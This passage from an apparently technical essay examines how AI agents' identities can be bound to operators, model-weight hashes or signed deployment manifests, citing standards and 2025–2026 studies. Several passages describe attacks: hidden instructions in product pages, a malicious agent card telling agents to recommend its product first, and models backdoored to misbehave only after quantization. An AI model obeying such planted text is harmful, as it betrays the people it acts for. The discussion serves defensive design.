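GLEIF also prefers this anchor because agreeing on a permanent identity for something as changeable as an agent could take years. It argues that counterparties may get most of what they need sooner by checking who controls an agent and what the agent may do. This argument is persuasive for payments, where a strict limit can contain the damage, but less so for the hospital, because an agent with valid authority to read patient records can still leak them.

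### Where the operator tells the counterparty too little

Changes A, B and C don't alter the wholesaler's LEI or the agent's mandate, so the supplier learns nothing about the new model. Change D is a partial exception. If the mandate covers only orders, the new payment tool is of little use until an officer signs a wider mandate, and anyone who checks the new mandate will see the added power. But the edited system prompt remains invisible, and so does the new tool if the original mandate already covered payments. GLEIF wants mandates to apply to a particular configuration of an agent, but it lists proving that the agent is running that configuration as unfinished work.

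The operator may also be a shell company. GLEIF places no restrictions on who may hold a vLEI, and it warns in its rules that a valid credential "does not assert that the Legal Entity is trustworthy". A fraudster could register a company with no assets, get it an LEI, pass every identity check honestly, buy $200,000 of stock on credit and let the company fail. The supplier would recover nothing, even though it knew exactly which company owed the money.

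A deposit held by a neutral party helps with small losses. If the wholesaler put down $5,000, the supplier could recover its handling costs on many mistaken orders of printer paper. Deposits are much less useful when the supplier sells on credit. A fraudster who forfeits $50,000 to keep $200,000 of stock still gains $150,000, and an honest buyer that had to deposit the full $200,000 would gain nothing from the credit. The supplier also needs to know whether the wholesaler has pledged the same deposit to anyone else, and both sides need someone to decide disputes.

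Insurance spreads the loss more cheaply, but the insurer has to estimate how the agent will behave. An insurer that knew no more than the supplier would have to charge at least $182, the expected loss calculated earlier, to cover a $10,000 order from an agent that might have changed unseen. If the wholesaler let the insurer inspect its change records, and the insurer found no changes, the premium could fall towards $45. Someone still has to check the model and the prompt, but insurance can give that job to a specialist. The insurer could then issue a credential, linked to the wholesaler's vLEI, recording the cover and its expiry date. Liability policies usually exclude deliberate fraud by the policyholder, so to protect itself from a shell company, the supplier would do better to buy its own cover against non-payment.

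Even a solvent, honest operator may run many agents that have little in common. Imagine a company with ten agents that handle equal numbers of deals. Nine of them fail in 0.5 percent of deals and the tenth fails in 10 percent. The company's overall failure rate is

(9 × 0.5% + 1 × 10%) / 10 = 1.45%.

A counterparty that knows only this figure will underestimate the tenth agent's failure rate by a factor of about seven and overestimate the others' by a factor of nearly three. The obvious remedy is to give each agent its own identifier under the operator's. GLEIF favors separate mandates and records for agents with different tasks, and Meunier and Major recommend separate keys and key directories for agents that an operator wants websites to tell apart.

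If each agent has its own identifier, an operator can retire an agent with a bad record and replace it with a new one that has no record. The counterparty can limit this by also tracking the operator's overall record, so that a new agent starts with the operator's average. An operator with hundreds of agents could still hide a few bad ones in that average, and the counterparty could not tell from the identifiers whether the operator had changed the model behind any of them.

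The operator may not have caused the fault. Suppose change A introduces a flaw that makes the agent order 400 boxes whenever someone asks for 40. The supplier can still claim from the wholesaler, which must then try to recover the money from the developer under a contract that may not allow it. GLEIF cites a legal analysis by Mollod and colleagues predicting that the terms of service for AI agents will shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. The wholesaler may then pay for a fault it could not have prevented, although it could have tested the update or chosen a model developer with better terms.

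A flaw like this would also affect every other company that uses the model. If suppliers record only operators, they will see mistakes by a hundred unrelated firms, and it may take them a long time to find the cause. An attribute naming the model would let them group the failures, provided it was accurate.

Finally, nobody has to register. Anyone can download a model with published weights and run an agent without an LEI or a signing key. An operator binding therefore works only when counterparties have a rule for agents that lack one. Meunier and Major warn against treating a missing signature as a sign of bad intent, since most web requests are unsigned. A supplier can still limit its risk, for example by selling printer paper to any agent that pays in advance but offering credit only to agents with a verified operator. This gives honest operators a reason to identify themselves, but it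 does little against agents that send spam or probe websites for weaknesses, because they don't need credit.

### Privacy and pairwise pseudonyms

When an agent's operator is a private person rather than a company, an identifier that leads to the operator can expose much of that person's life. Suppose a woman uses three agents to order medicine, look for a new job and book a therapist. If all three present the same identifier for her, the pharmacy, the job site and the clinic can match their records. Giving each agent a separate identifier does not prevent this if each credential still names her as the operator.

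The usual remedy is a pairwise pseudonym, an identifier that is different for each service but stays the same whenever the person returns to that service. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, already offers this option. An issuer that knows who the person is can compute the pseudonym with a hash function:

pseudonym = H(secret, person's account number, service's name).

The same inputs always give the same result, so the pharmacy can recognize a returning customer and refuse one who has cheated it. The job site gets an unrelated value. The secret prevents the services from hashing a list of known account numbers and looking for matches. If the issuer gives each person only one account, someone who cheats cannot get a second pseudonym at the same service. Friedman and Resnick wanted this property from a once-in-a-lifetime identifier.

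Pairwise pseudonyms have drawbacks. A new shop cannot see the woman's good record at the pharmacy, so it has no history by which to judge her agent. The issuer can link all of a person's pseudonyms, so it must be trustworthy and well protected. Services can also often match people by other means, such as a delivery address, a payment card or the timing of requests.

The owner of a pseudonym can still face a claim, because the issuer can keep the real name sealed until a court or authority orders its release. GLEIF describes a comparable plan for zERC20, a system for private digital payments. After a legally binding request, zERC20's operator would give investigators a key to one account's history without the holder's consent, while other accounts would stay private.

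Companies have a milder form of the same problem. An LEI is public by design, but a company's transactions can reveal its suppliers, prices and cash position. A supplier that sees a $20,000 spending limit in an agent's mandate may also raise its price. GLEIF points to cryptographic proofs that could show the limit is high enough for an order without revealing the figure.

Pseudonyms may also conflict with the disclosure duty in Article 50. If the woman's agent chats with a person at the clinic, the Commission expects the agent to disclose whom it is acting for. In the paragraph that sets out this duty, the Commission does not specify whether a pseudonym is enough. It bases the duty on transparency about who delegated authority and who is accountable. A pseudonym that a court can trace might meet that aim, but a provider that relies on one takes a legal risk until the Commission or a court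 decides the question.

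## Binding the identifier to a hash of the model weights

An identifier bound to the weights alerts the supplier to the changes that an operator binding misses, because changes A, B and C all produce new weights and so a new hash. But the wholesaler needs the weight files to compute a hash, and it doesn't have them while it rents its model. Suppose for now that it instead downloads an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, and runs its own copy.

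### Hashing and signing 140 GB

The model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, they take up 140 GB. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, recommends splitting weights into files of around 20 GB, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). This model's weights would therefore come as seven files, called shards. Smaller files would come with them, such as the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model reads.

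A hash function reads bytes in sequence, so two people hashing the same model will get the same result only if they agree on the file format, the division into files and the order. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), published in June 2025 by the Open Source Security Foundation, handles this with a manifest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the manifest as a list of every file in the model with its hash, with a single digital signature over the whole list. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing the model doesn't alter it.

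Signing takes four steps:

1. The signing program hashes each file with a standard function such as SHA-256.
2. It writes the file names and hashes in a fixed layout and order, which makes the manifest.
3. It can also hash the manifest, which gives a single "root hash" for the whole model.
4. The developer signs the manifest.

Anyone who downloads the model checks the signature, hashes their own copy of each file and compares the results with the list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), makes the root hash optional, but that hash is the convenient value to bind an identifier to.

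When Red Hat signed a small IBM model and then deleted one configuration file, verification failed even though the weights had not changed. The designer therefore has to decide which files the identifier covers. Sigstore's *model_signing*, the software library that implements OMS, lets a signer leave out files such as the README. If the README were included, correcting a typo in it would give the agent a new identity.

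At 2 GB per second, hashing 140 GB takes 70 seconds. A computer that hashed all seven shards at once could finish in about ten seconds if its disk could deliver 14 GB per second. Many machines are slower. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, say that hashing a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor takes several minutes, and propose hashing on the graphics processors that run the model. Hashing there would also narrow a security gap, since an attacker can swap a file after the check but before the model loads.

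The signer can use an ordinary certificate or the open-source service Sigstore. Sigstore issues a certificate that is tied to the signer's login and valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a public log of signatures makes it hard for a rogue employee to release a model in the company's name unnoticed. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. Verification has lagged behind signing, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators still have to set it up by hand on the servers that download models.

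### New hash, nearly the same model

The wholesaler may convert the model to a file format that suits its server, which can change the hash even if every weight stays the same. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, converted one published model with two versions of the same program. The weights were identical, but the newer version wrote different descriptive data into the file.

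A designer can avoid this problem by hashing the weights themselves instead of the files. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual's draft for an internet standard, proposes hashing each layer of a large model separately. The program then hashes the layer hashes together in pairs and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing the weights changes the root, but renaming the files or dividing the weights into different shards does not.

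Quantization changes the weights by rounding each one to fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. At four bits per weight, the 140 GB model shrinks to a little over 35 GB. Liu and Tsai point out that people who run models on their own machines mostly use quantized files, while the developer's signature covers the originals.

Even the same rounding procedure can give different files. Liu and Tsai quantized a model with 1.5 billion parameters on an Apple computer and a Linux machine with the same release of the same program, and the files differed in three of the four formats they tried. The Apple version combined a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. The small rounding differences changed some of the scale factors the program chose for blocks of weights, and so changed the stored numbers.

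The two versions performed almost identically. Their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, was 10.744 and 10.750, a difference of 0.06 percent that could be chance. This is good evidence that a hash can change when performance barely does. It does not show that rounding is harmless, because the test used one small model and one set of texts, and compared two quantized files with each other, not with the original. In another of their tests, a rebuilt file held the same weights as the published one but encoded blocks of zeros differently, so the hashes differed.

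A hash shows only whether two inputs are the same. Changing one weight flips about half of the 256 bits in a SHA-256 hash, and so does replacing the whole model. A supplier comparing the old and new hashes therefore cannot tell a trivial conversion from change C, the swap to a cheaper model. Separate hashes for each file or layer would show where the change was, but not how much it mattered.

### Same base hash, different model

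The opposite problem arises with adapters, small sets of extra weights that an operator trains and loads beside the original model. In a common method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weight matrix *W* of a layer stays fixed, and training produces two thin matrices, *A* and *B*. For an input *x*, the layer then computes

*Wx* + *BAx*.

If the layer has 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, *W* contains about 67 million numbers. If the inner dimension of *A* and *B* is 16, together they contain 262,144, or 0.4 percent as many, but an adapter's size does not indicate how much it affects behavior. The wholesaler could make change B with such an adapter, and its base files would still match the developer's published hash.

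Spoczynski and Melara argue that a verifier must check both the base and the adapter and confirm that they belong together. A manifest makes this possible if it lists both, along with any setting that controls how strongly the adapter acts. The wholesaler could also merge the adapter into the model by computing *W* + *BA* and saving the result. The merged model would behave almost exactly as before, but its base files would have a new hash. If the identifier covered only the base files, fine-tuning would therefore produce a new identity only if the wholesaler merged the adapter.

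Changing the tokenizer or the chat template, which marks where each message starts and ends, can also change the model's behavior, even if the weights stay the same. OMS can cover these files too, so a designer who wants to detect such changes should bind the identifier to the root of the whole manifest.

### Lineage records

If the wholesaler fine-tunes the model, it can sign a lineage record stating that the new model came from the old one. CoSAI recommends a new signature for every fine-tuned or quantized version, with a link to the model it came from. In Sharif's draft, each signed record contains a hash of the previous one, so a reader can trace a running model back to its training data. A record for change B might contain the hashes of the parent, the new weights and the training data, along with the date, method and wholesaler's signature.

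The signature shows that the wholesaler made this statement, but the model might have come from somewhere else. A checker can sometimes test a statement about quantization by repeating the quantization. Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most-downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded the software build, such as the compiler settings, used to make its files. They then tried to rebuild eight files from four collections. Once they supplied the right build setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven exactly on one type of processor.

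Recomputing the calibration data that guides the rounding from the same text gave slightly different values, and using them changed 141 of the model's 335 weight matrices and other arrays. A useful lineage record for a quantized model therefore has to include the exact calibration file, or its hash, as well as the program's version and settings.

Repeating a fine-tuning run is harder, because training involves random choices and depends on the hardware. In most cases the supplier will have to trust what the wholesaler says about the lineage. CoSAI accepts this and lets each recipient decide which signers to trust, and stop trusting any that turn out to have lied.

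A quantized model can also be harmful even when the record of its origin is accurate. Sharif cites research in which attackers built models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved after quantization, with a success rate of 88.7 percent. Sharif proposes recording the rounding error in each layer and rejecting models with unusually large errors, but Liu and Tsai found that a small, targeted edit could escape a statistical check of this kind. Repeating the quantization doesn't help if the original model was malicious, because an honest quantizer would produce the same harmful result. An auditor who has tested the parent model should therefore test the quantized one as well.

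Lineage is more useful for tracing faults. If someone finds a flaw in the original model, its developer or an auditor can use the records to find fine-tuned versions that may share it. After change B, the supplier would also know that it was dealing with a model related to one it had a year's experience with, which is better than having only a hash with no history.

### Models behind an API

The wholesaler in the running example rents its model, so it cannot compute any of these hashes. It sees only the model name it puts in its requests and perhaps a backend marker, a code in the response that changes when the developer alters its servers. The developer's policy determines what the name guarantees.

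In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that each model ID refers to one fixed set of weights. IDs used to include a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, IDs such as claude-opus-5 have had no date but still refer to a fixed version. For some older models, Anthropic also accepts shorter names that point to the newest dated version. Anthropic can still change the system that serves the model without changing the ID, including the safety classifiers and the software that selects the model's output, and it warns that this occasionally causes minor differences in behavior.

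OpenAI takes a looser approach with some names. Its *Changelog* lists four updates to chat-latest between June 24 and November 24, 2026, and the company recommends other models for production use. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the two models handled images, kept both names and advised customers who use images to rerun their tests. The fix may not have changed the weights, but test results from before the fix no longer described the product.

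| Name in the request | What it refers to | What can change or has changed |
|---|---|---|
| claude-opus-5 | One fixed set of weights | The server software around the model |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | The newest dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The weights, if a newer dated version appears |
| chat-latest | The newest model in ChatGPT for paying users | The model, at intervals of six to nine weeks in late 2026 |
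| gpt-6-sol | A named release | Image handling, three days after release |

Model names also expire. OpenAI will shut down gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 on December 10, 2026, about 16 months after the date in its name. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer could not tell whether the undated name gpt-5-mini would keep working. An operator that binds an identifier to a dated name will eventually have to replace the identifier, even if the agent still works well.

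Model names also don't correspond one-to-one with sets of weights. Anthropic's claude-opus-5 is called anthropic.claude-opus-5 on Amazon's cloud service, so a program that compares names would treat them as two models. OpenAI's gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare combines a model with a scaffold for clinical questions, so its name covers more than the weights.

Only the developer can connect a model's name to a hash of its weights. It could do so without revealing the weights by publishing a signed statement that the name refers to weights with that hash. Outsiders could not check the statement, but an auditor with access to the developer's files could. If the developer later substituted other weights, they would not match the published hash. Sharif would also have the developer's server sign every response, along with the model's name, the hash of its weights and a hash of the request. The wholesaler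 could then pass the signed response to the supplier.

The supplier would still depend on the developer's honesty. Sharif lists quietly substituting a cheaper model as a threat, and a developer that did this could keep signing the old hash. Proving that the hashed weights are the ones running requires further evidence, such as hardware attestation.

### What a matching hash is worth

The main advantage of binding an identifier to a hash of the weights is that test results from one copy of a model can be reused for other copies. CoSAI describes signed claims that a model with a particular hash achieved a particular score. Suppose an auditor tests whether a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in documents. A hospital that deals with an agent with the same weights can use the result without repeating the test, even if the auditor has never heard of the agent's operator. The result is only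 partial evidence about the agent, because its prompt and scaffold may differ from those the auditor used.

Counterparties can also pool their records of failures under the model's hash. Suppose a fault in the weights makes purchasing agents misread one order in 1,000. A supplier with 200 orders has an 18 percent chance of seeing a misread order at least once (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). If 100 such suppliers pooled their records, they would expect 20 failures in 20,000 orders, enough to start looking for a common cause.

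The same pooling can be unfair, because thousands of unrelated operators may use the same weights, and some will give the model poor instructions or dangerous tools. The hash also doesn't identify who will pay for a bad order. The signature on the manifest may identify the developer, but the supplier's contract is with the wholesaler.

A hash also cannot distinguish one agent from another. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposed identity framework that puts a hash of the model's parameters and the software version into an agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. They also warn that hundreds of copies of an agent can present the same credential, for example to outvote others in a reputation system. A published hash is even easier to reuse, because an agent running any model can quote it.

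After change D, meanwhile, the supplier would still find a perfect match, although the agent could now pay invoices.

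## Binding the identifier to the full deployment configuration

To notice change D, the supplier needs an identifier that covers the agent's prompt and tools as well as its model. The wholesaler can create one by signing a manifest of the deployment and binding "buyer-4471" to the manifest's hash. It has to decide what to include in the manifest, because changing any included item produces a new hash, while anything left out can change without the supplier knowing.

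### The manifest, line by line

After change D, the purchasing agent's manifest might have eight lines.

| Line | Entry | Which changes alter it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Developer, model name and version, and a hash of the weights if available | B and C; A only if the name, version or hash changes |
| 2. Sampling settings | How much randomness the model uses in choosing words; maximum length of an answer | None of the four |
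| 3. System prompt | Full text | D |
| 4. Tools | Name, version, input format, permissions and, where possible, a hash of the code | D |
| 5. Scaffold | Hash of the program and the software libraries it uses | None of the four |
| 6. Payment limit | $20,000 per invoice | D, which introduced payments |
| 7. Other safeguards | Orders that need a manager's approval; filters for hidden instructions | None, unless D came with new safeguards |
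| 8. Memory policy | What the agent may save, for how long, and who may edit it | None of the four |

If the wholesaler rents its model and the developer supplies no hash, line 1 contains only a name and version, so change A can go undetected under this binding too.

Line 6 is useful only if the scaffold enforces the limit. If the limit is only a sentence in the prompt, the model might overlook it or an attacker might persuade the model to ignore it.

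As with a model's files, the wholesaler and the supplier have to agree on the manifest's exact form before they hash it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, which covers passing tasks between agents, prescribes a standard scheme for this that sorts the fields by name, writes numbers in a uniform way and removes unnecessary spaces.

### What to leave out

An agent's behavior also depends on material that changes too quickly to list. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) binds the agent's identity to the model, tool definitions and permissions, which determine what actions are possible and change infrequently. Zhou uses signed logs to cover the conversation, the user's instructions and the agent's memories, since these change with every interaction and determine which actions the agent takes. The system prompt fits neither group neatly, because it is an instruction that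 stays in place from one order to the next. The wholesaler should list it, since an edit can change how the agent handles every later order.

A manifest that included the web pages the agent reads might change several times during a single order. If it leaves them out, an attacker can hide instructions in a product page and redirect the agent while every hash still matches. Zhou cites recorded attacks on a research assistant made by NVIDIA, in which planting false content worked in every trial run without defenses. The manifest can list the filter that is supposed to catch such text, but it can't list the text itself.

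Live memory has to stay out of the manifest for the same reason, so an agent with a year of notes on the supplier has the same manifest as a fresh copy with none. So would an agent whose notes contain a fraudster's bank account number in place of the supplier's. The memory policy limits who can write such a note, but it doesn't show whether anyone has. The wholesaler could sign and date a hash of each day's memory backup, which would help it prove after an incident which notes the agent had.

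Many tools run on other companies' servers, so the wholesaler cannot see their code and can hash only each tool's name, version and input format. Zhou concedes that a tool's owner could change the code without changing any of these. For example, a price-comparison service might start to favor sellers that pay it, and the purchasing agent would then place different orders under an unchanged manifest. The service could sign a hash of its own code, but the supplier would have to trust that signature much as it trusts a model developer's.

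The manifest can accurately list a tool that runs code, but the agent can use that tool to run almost any program, including one that makes payments. The wholesaler should also list the restrictions on the tool, such as which network addresses its programs can reach.

### Showing one line and hiding the rest

The system prompt may contain the wholesaler's negotiating rules, which the supplier should not see. If the wholesaler hashed the manifest as a whole, the supplier would need every line to recompute the hash. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, which Sharif proposes for a model's layers, also lets the wholesaler prove that one line is in the manifest without revealing the others.

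The wholesaler first hashes each line separately. In the definition given in *PrivaDE* (2025), a paper on data marketplaces, the hash of line *i* is

ℓ<sub>i</sub> = H(leaf ‖ i ‖ m<sub>i</sub>),

where m<sub>i</sub> is the line's text and ‖ means joining pieces end to end. Including the line number prevents anyone from passing off one line as another. The program then hashes the results in pairs,

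v = H(node ‖ v<sub>left</sub> ‖ v<sub>right</sub>),

so that eight hashes become four, then two, then a single root, which the wholesaler signs. The labels "leaf" and "node" stop anyone from presenting a pair of hashes as if it were a line of the manifest.

Suppose the wholesaler rewrites the prompt a month after change D. The supplier wants to know whether the agent can still pay invoices of up to $20,000. The wholesaler sends line 6 and three hashes: the hash of line 5, the combined hash of lines 7 and 8, and the combined hash of lines 1 to 4. The supplier then takes four steps:

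1. It hashes line 6.
2. It hashes the result together with the hash of line 5.
3. It hashes that result together with the hash for lines 7 and 8.
4. It hashes that result together with the hash for lines 1 to 4, which should give the signed root.

If the supplier does this for both the old and the new manifest, it can confirm that the limit is the same. The prompt, on line 3, stays hidden inside the hash for lines 1 to 4, so the supplier can see that something in those lines has changed, but not what.

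The three hashes take up 96 bytes. *VeriSBOM* (2026) explains, for lists of software components, that the number of hashes grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so a list of 1,000 components needs only ten. The wholesaler can also prove several lines at once, because a single proof can cover any chosen set of entries, as *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes.

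The wholesaler also has to stop anyone from guessing a short value, such as the payment limit, from its hash, just as the issuer of pairwise pseudonyms has to protect account numbers. *Verifiable Settlement and Pricing for Local Energy Markets* (2026) protects account balances from such guessing by hashing each one together with a fresh random number. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, hides the details of tool calls with a 32-byte random number called a salt. The agent reveals the salt only for the calls it needs to prove.

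The wholesaler can add a salt to each line in the same way. If it keeps the same salt until the line changes, the hash stays the same too, so the supplier can tell that a secret line has not changed without reading it. For parts that many companies share, such as an open-source scaffold, the wholesaler should publish the unsalted hash so that suppliers can pool their experience.

A hash tree can prove that an item is on the list, but not that another item is absent. If every tool had its own line, the wholesaler could show the supplier the harmless tools and hide the payment tool. Line 4 should therefore list every tool name, each with a salted hash of the tool's details. When the wholesaler opens that line, the supplier sees every name but none of the details.

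*SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), an internet draft that a newer one has replaced, proposes using SD-JWT for agents on the A2A protocol. In this format, the issuer signs a flat list of salted hashes and the holder chooses which fields to reveal. For eight lines this works about as well as a tree, because all eight hashes fit in 256 bytes.

### Certificates that lapse when a tool changes

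Zhou's "capability-bound certificate" puts part of such a manifest into a credential that stops working if the agent's tools change. It extends X.509, the certificate format used to secure websites, and contains the agent's public key, the model's provider, name and version, limits on what the agent may do and delegate, and a SHA-256 hash of the agent's tool list. The list gives each tool's ID, version, permissions and a hash of its code. If the code is secret, the hash covers the tool's public description instead. Zhou contrasts this with BAID, a system that binds identity to an agent's program code, which stays the same when the agent gains a new tool.

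Suppose the purchasing agent asks to use the wholesaler's bank login. A verifier first checks the signatures that link the agent's certificate to a trusted authority. It then hashes the agent's current tool list and compares the result with the hash in the certificate. Finally, it checks that the agent is allowed to use a login this sensitive and that nobody has revoked the certificate. If someone has added a payment tool without getting a new certificate, the hashes differ and the verifier refuses access.

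The checks add very little time to a tool call. On an Apple M2 chip, verifying the chain of signatures took 97 microseconds and hashing a list of ten tools took 5.1 microseconds, while a typical tool call takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. The verifier needs to see the whole tool list to check its hash. Zhou also tested BBS+, a signature scheme that lets an agent reveal only some fields. With BBS+, an agent can prove that its model is on an approved list without naming the model, which a hash tree cannot do. Verifying a BBS+ proof took 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long as verifying the chain of signatures.

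Zhou tested the certificates as part of a larger system that also keeps signed logs and reruns some of the model's work. Five agents carried out research tasks using Claude models, and Zhou staged seven attacks on them. OAuth detected none of the attacks. The system detected all seven, and it caught both an added tool and a tool whose code had changed under the same name and version. It raised no false alarms in 90 runs without an attack. But Zhou designed both the attacks and the defenses, so these results are weak evidence of how well the system would work against an attacker who tries to get around it.

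The threat model matters more for the supplier. Zhou's attacker can control the network, take over some of the agents, start rogue agents with new keys, and change an agent's tools. The attacker cannot forge signatures, find two inputs with the same hash, or compromise anyone who is not an agent, so Zhou assumes that the certificate authority and the people and organizations that run the agents are honest.

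That assumption suits a company that wants to stop its own agents from acquiring unapproved tools. But the supplier may not trust the wholesaler. If the wholesaler both issues the certificate and provides the tool list for comparison, it can leave the payment tool off both. The supplier would need an independent issuer and evidence of which tools the running agent has.

The certificate also covers less than the full manifest. The new payment tool in change D invalidates it, but it has no field for the system prompt, so editing only the prompt would leave it valid. Change C shows up in the model's name, but change A can again go unnoticed.

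### Signed agent cards

Some companies already publish a simpler description of their agents. Under the A2A protocol, which Google released in April 2025, an agent that accepts tasks must have an agent card, a file that lists its name, description, version, web address, skills and login requirements. The card has no standard field for the model, the system prompt or the tools' code. The skills are short descriptions for other agents to read, and the publisher chooses the version number.

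Signing the card is optional. To sign it, the publisher puts the card in the standard form, leaves out the signature field and signs the rest. The reader prepares its own copy the same way and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026) explains that this protects the card from tampering, but the reader still has to decide whether to trust the organization that holds the key. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the protocol also has no way to attach obligations to the legal person behind an agent.

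Public cards are still rare. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards, though the search would have missed those in private registries. Two reviewers classed 282 of them as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. In the malicious card, the publisher told agents recommending crypto tools that its own product "should be the top recommendation". A valid signature would not have protected those agents, because the publisher wrote the text itself.

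Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also had AI models screen the cards. The best model caught 97 percent of attacks planted in real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7 percent of the benign originals. But screening a card cannot show whether the agent behaves as the card describes. Otsuka and colleagues object more broadly that cards are self-declared and that no third party confirms which model an agent uses or how it behaves.

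Agent cards also give this supplier too little information, because a card describes the agent that receives a task, and the request carries only a message and whatever login credentials the receiver requires. The purchasing agent can read the card of the supplier's agent, but the supplier learns nothing comparable about the purchasing agent unless the wholesaler publishes a card too.

If the wholesaler does publish an agent card, it could put the root of its manifest in the card's extension field, alongside the agent's certificate and the hash of its tool list, which Zhou proposes putting there. It would also need to tell clients how long they may cache the card. The A2A specification encourages caching because cards change infrequently, but a manifest root might change every week.

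### The agent as its memory and code

A manifest describes an agent by its current parts. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, instead define an agent by what it keeps when its owner replaces some of them. At time *t*, the persistent agent is

P<sub>t</sub> = (I<sub>t</sub>, M<sub>t</sub>, B<sub>t</sub>),

where I<sub>t</sub> is its identity record, M<sub>t</sub> its memory and unfinished work, and B<sub>t</sub> its "body", which includes its own code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the harness and the host machine are replaceable, and so are its chat accounts. The harness here is a product such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, which calls the model and runs its tools.

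By this definition, the wholesaler still has the same agent after all four changes. Changes A, B and C replace the model, which Zhao and Zhao treat as a migration. Change D produces a new version of the body. The agent's lineage continues if someone with authority approves the new version and the records link it to the old one.

In one test, Zhao and Zhao moved an agent between a laptop and a desktop, from Codex to Claude Code, and from Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, memory, body and 22 past task numbers survived. In another, five agents each began a small calculation in Codex, continued it in a system called Muse, and returned to Codex. All five succeeded on the first attempt under an operator's supervision. These tests show that an agent's records can survive a change of model, but not that the agent behaves the same afterwards, and Zhao and Zhao do not claim that it does. The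 calculations were simple, and the researchers did not know which model Muse was using.

This definition makes the agent's owner less dependent on any one developer. If the wholesaler switches to another developer's model, it keeps the agent's unfinished orders and its notes on delivery days. The migration rules also prevent two copies from acting as the original at the same time. The old copy has to stop before the new one receives authority to continue, so copying the agent's memory is not enough to take over its role. This works only among copies that follow the rules, and a stolen copy with working passwords could still place orders.

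The same continuity can hide what matters most to the supplier, which is the model making the decisions. After change C, the identity and memories would be the same, but the supplier would never have encountered the model. The new model might even refer to last spring's late delivery, and so seem like the agent the supplier already knew. None of the six rules for a valid migration mentions notifying the companies that deal with the agent. To learn that the model had changed, the supplier would need to see line 1 of the manifest, or at least its hash.

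### Can a record build up if the configuration keeps changing?

The main objection to this binding is that agents change too often for any configuration to build up a record. Zhou gives the example of an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, which makes about 520 changes a year. Even if the wholesaler installs each week's updates together, the agent goes through 52 configurations a year. The supplier receives about 200 orders a year, or roughly four per configuration.

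In the earlier model of the supplier's estimates, a new agent has an expected failure rate of 5 percent. Four clean orders lower it only to 1/24, or 4.2 percent. The expected loss on a $10,000 order is then $417, while the profit is $100. To break even, the supplier would need 80 clean orders from one configuration. That would take about 20 weeks, and no configuration lasts that long if every update creates a new identity.

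Zhou suggests two ways to reduce the number of new certificates that need attention. A certificate could cover a range of versions, such as every 2.x release of a search tool, or it could expire quickly and renew automatically. Each certificate operation takes less than 100 microseconds, so frequent renewal would need little computing time. But Zhou also wants a person or organization to reauthorize an agent after any change to its capabilities, and automatic renewal would bypass that step unless a person or program examined each change first.

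Hashing the components separately is better. The supplier can then see, for example, that only the stock-lookup tool has changed and the model, prompt and payment limit have not, so it doesn't have to discard its whole record because of one small update.

Suppose the supplier has had 200 clean orders from one configuration when the wholesaler updates the stock-lookup tool. The supplier judges that such an update has a 2 percent chance of making the agent as unpredictable as a new one. Its estimated failure rate becomes

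0.98 × 1/220 + 0.02 × 1/20 ≈ 0.55 percent.

The supplier's expected loss on a $10,000 order is about $55, so it should accept. If it knew only that the root had changed, it would treat the agent as new, expect to lose $500, and refuse.

The 2 percent figure is invented, and a real supplier would need evidence of how much each kind of change affects behavior. The supplier would also have to assess components together, because a payment tool that was safe under the old prompt may be dangerous under a new one. Small risks also add up. If each of 52 weekly updates has a 2 percent chance of mattering, the chance that at least one matters is about 65 percent (1 − 0.98<sup>52</sup>). The supplier should therefore give recent orders more weight than old ones.

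The wholesaler can also weaken the method by how it divides up its agent. If it moved its negotiating rules from the system prompt to a memory file, it could rewrite them every day without changing line 3. Even an honest wholesaler might not want to reveal when each part changes, because a supplier that saw a new pricing tool appear just before a contract renewal could guess why. Releasing updates once a month would reveal less and let each configuration build up a longer record, but security fixes could not always wait that long.

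## Checking that the running agent matches its declared identity

The wholesaler writes its own manifest, so it could sign one that names an expensive model and then run a cheap one. To rely on the manifest, the supplier needs evidence about the agent actually placing the orders. That evidence can come from the hardware the agent runs on, a mathematical proof of what a program did, repeating the agent's work, or testing a model's answers without access to its internals.

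### Hardware attestation

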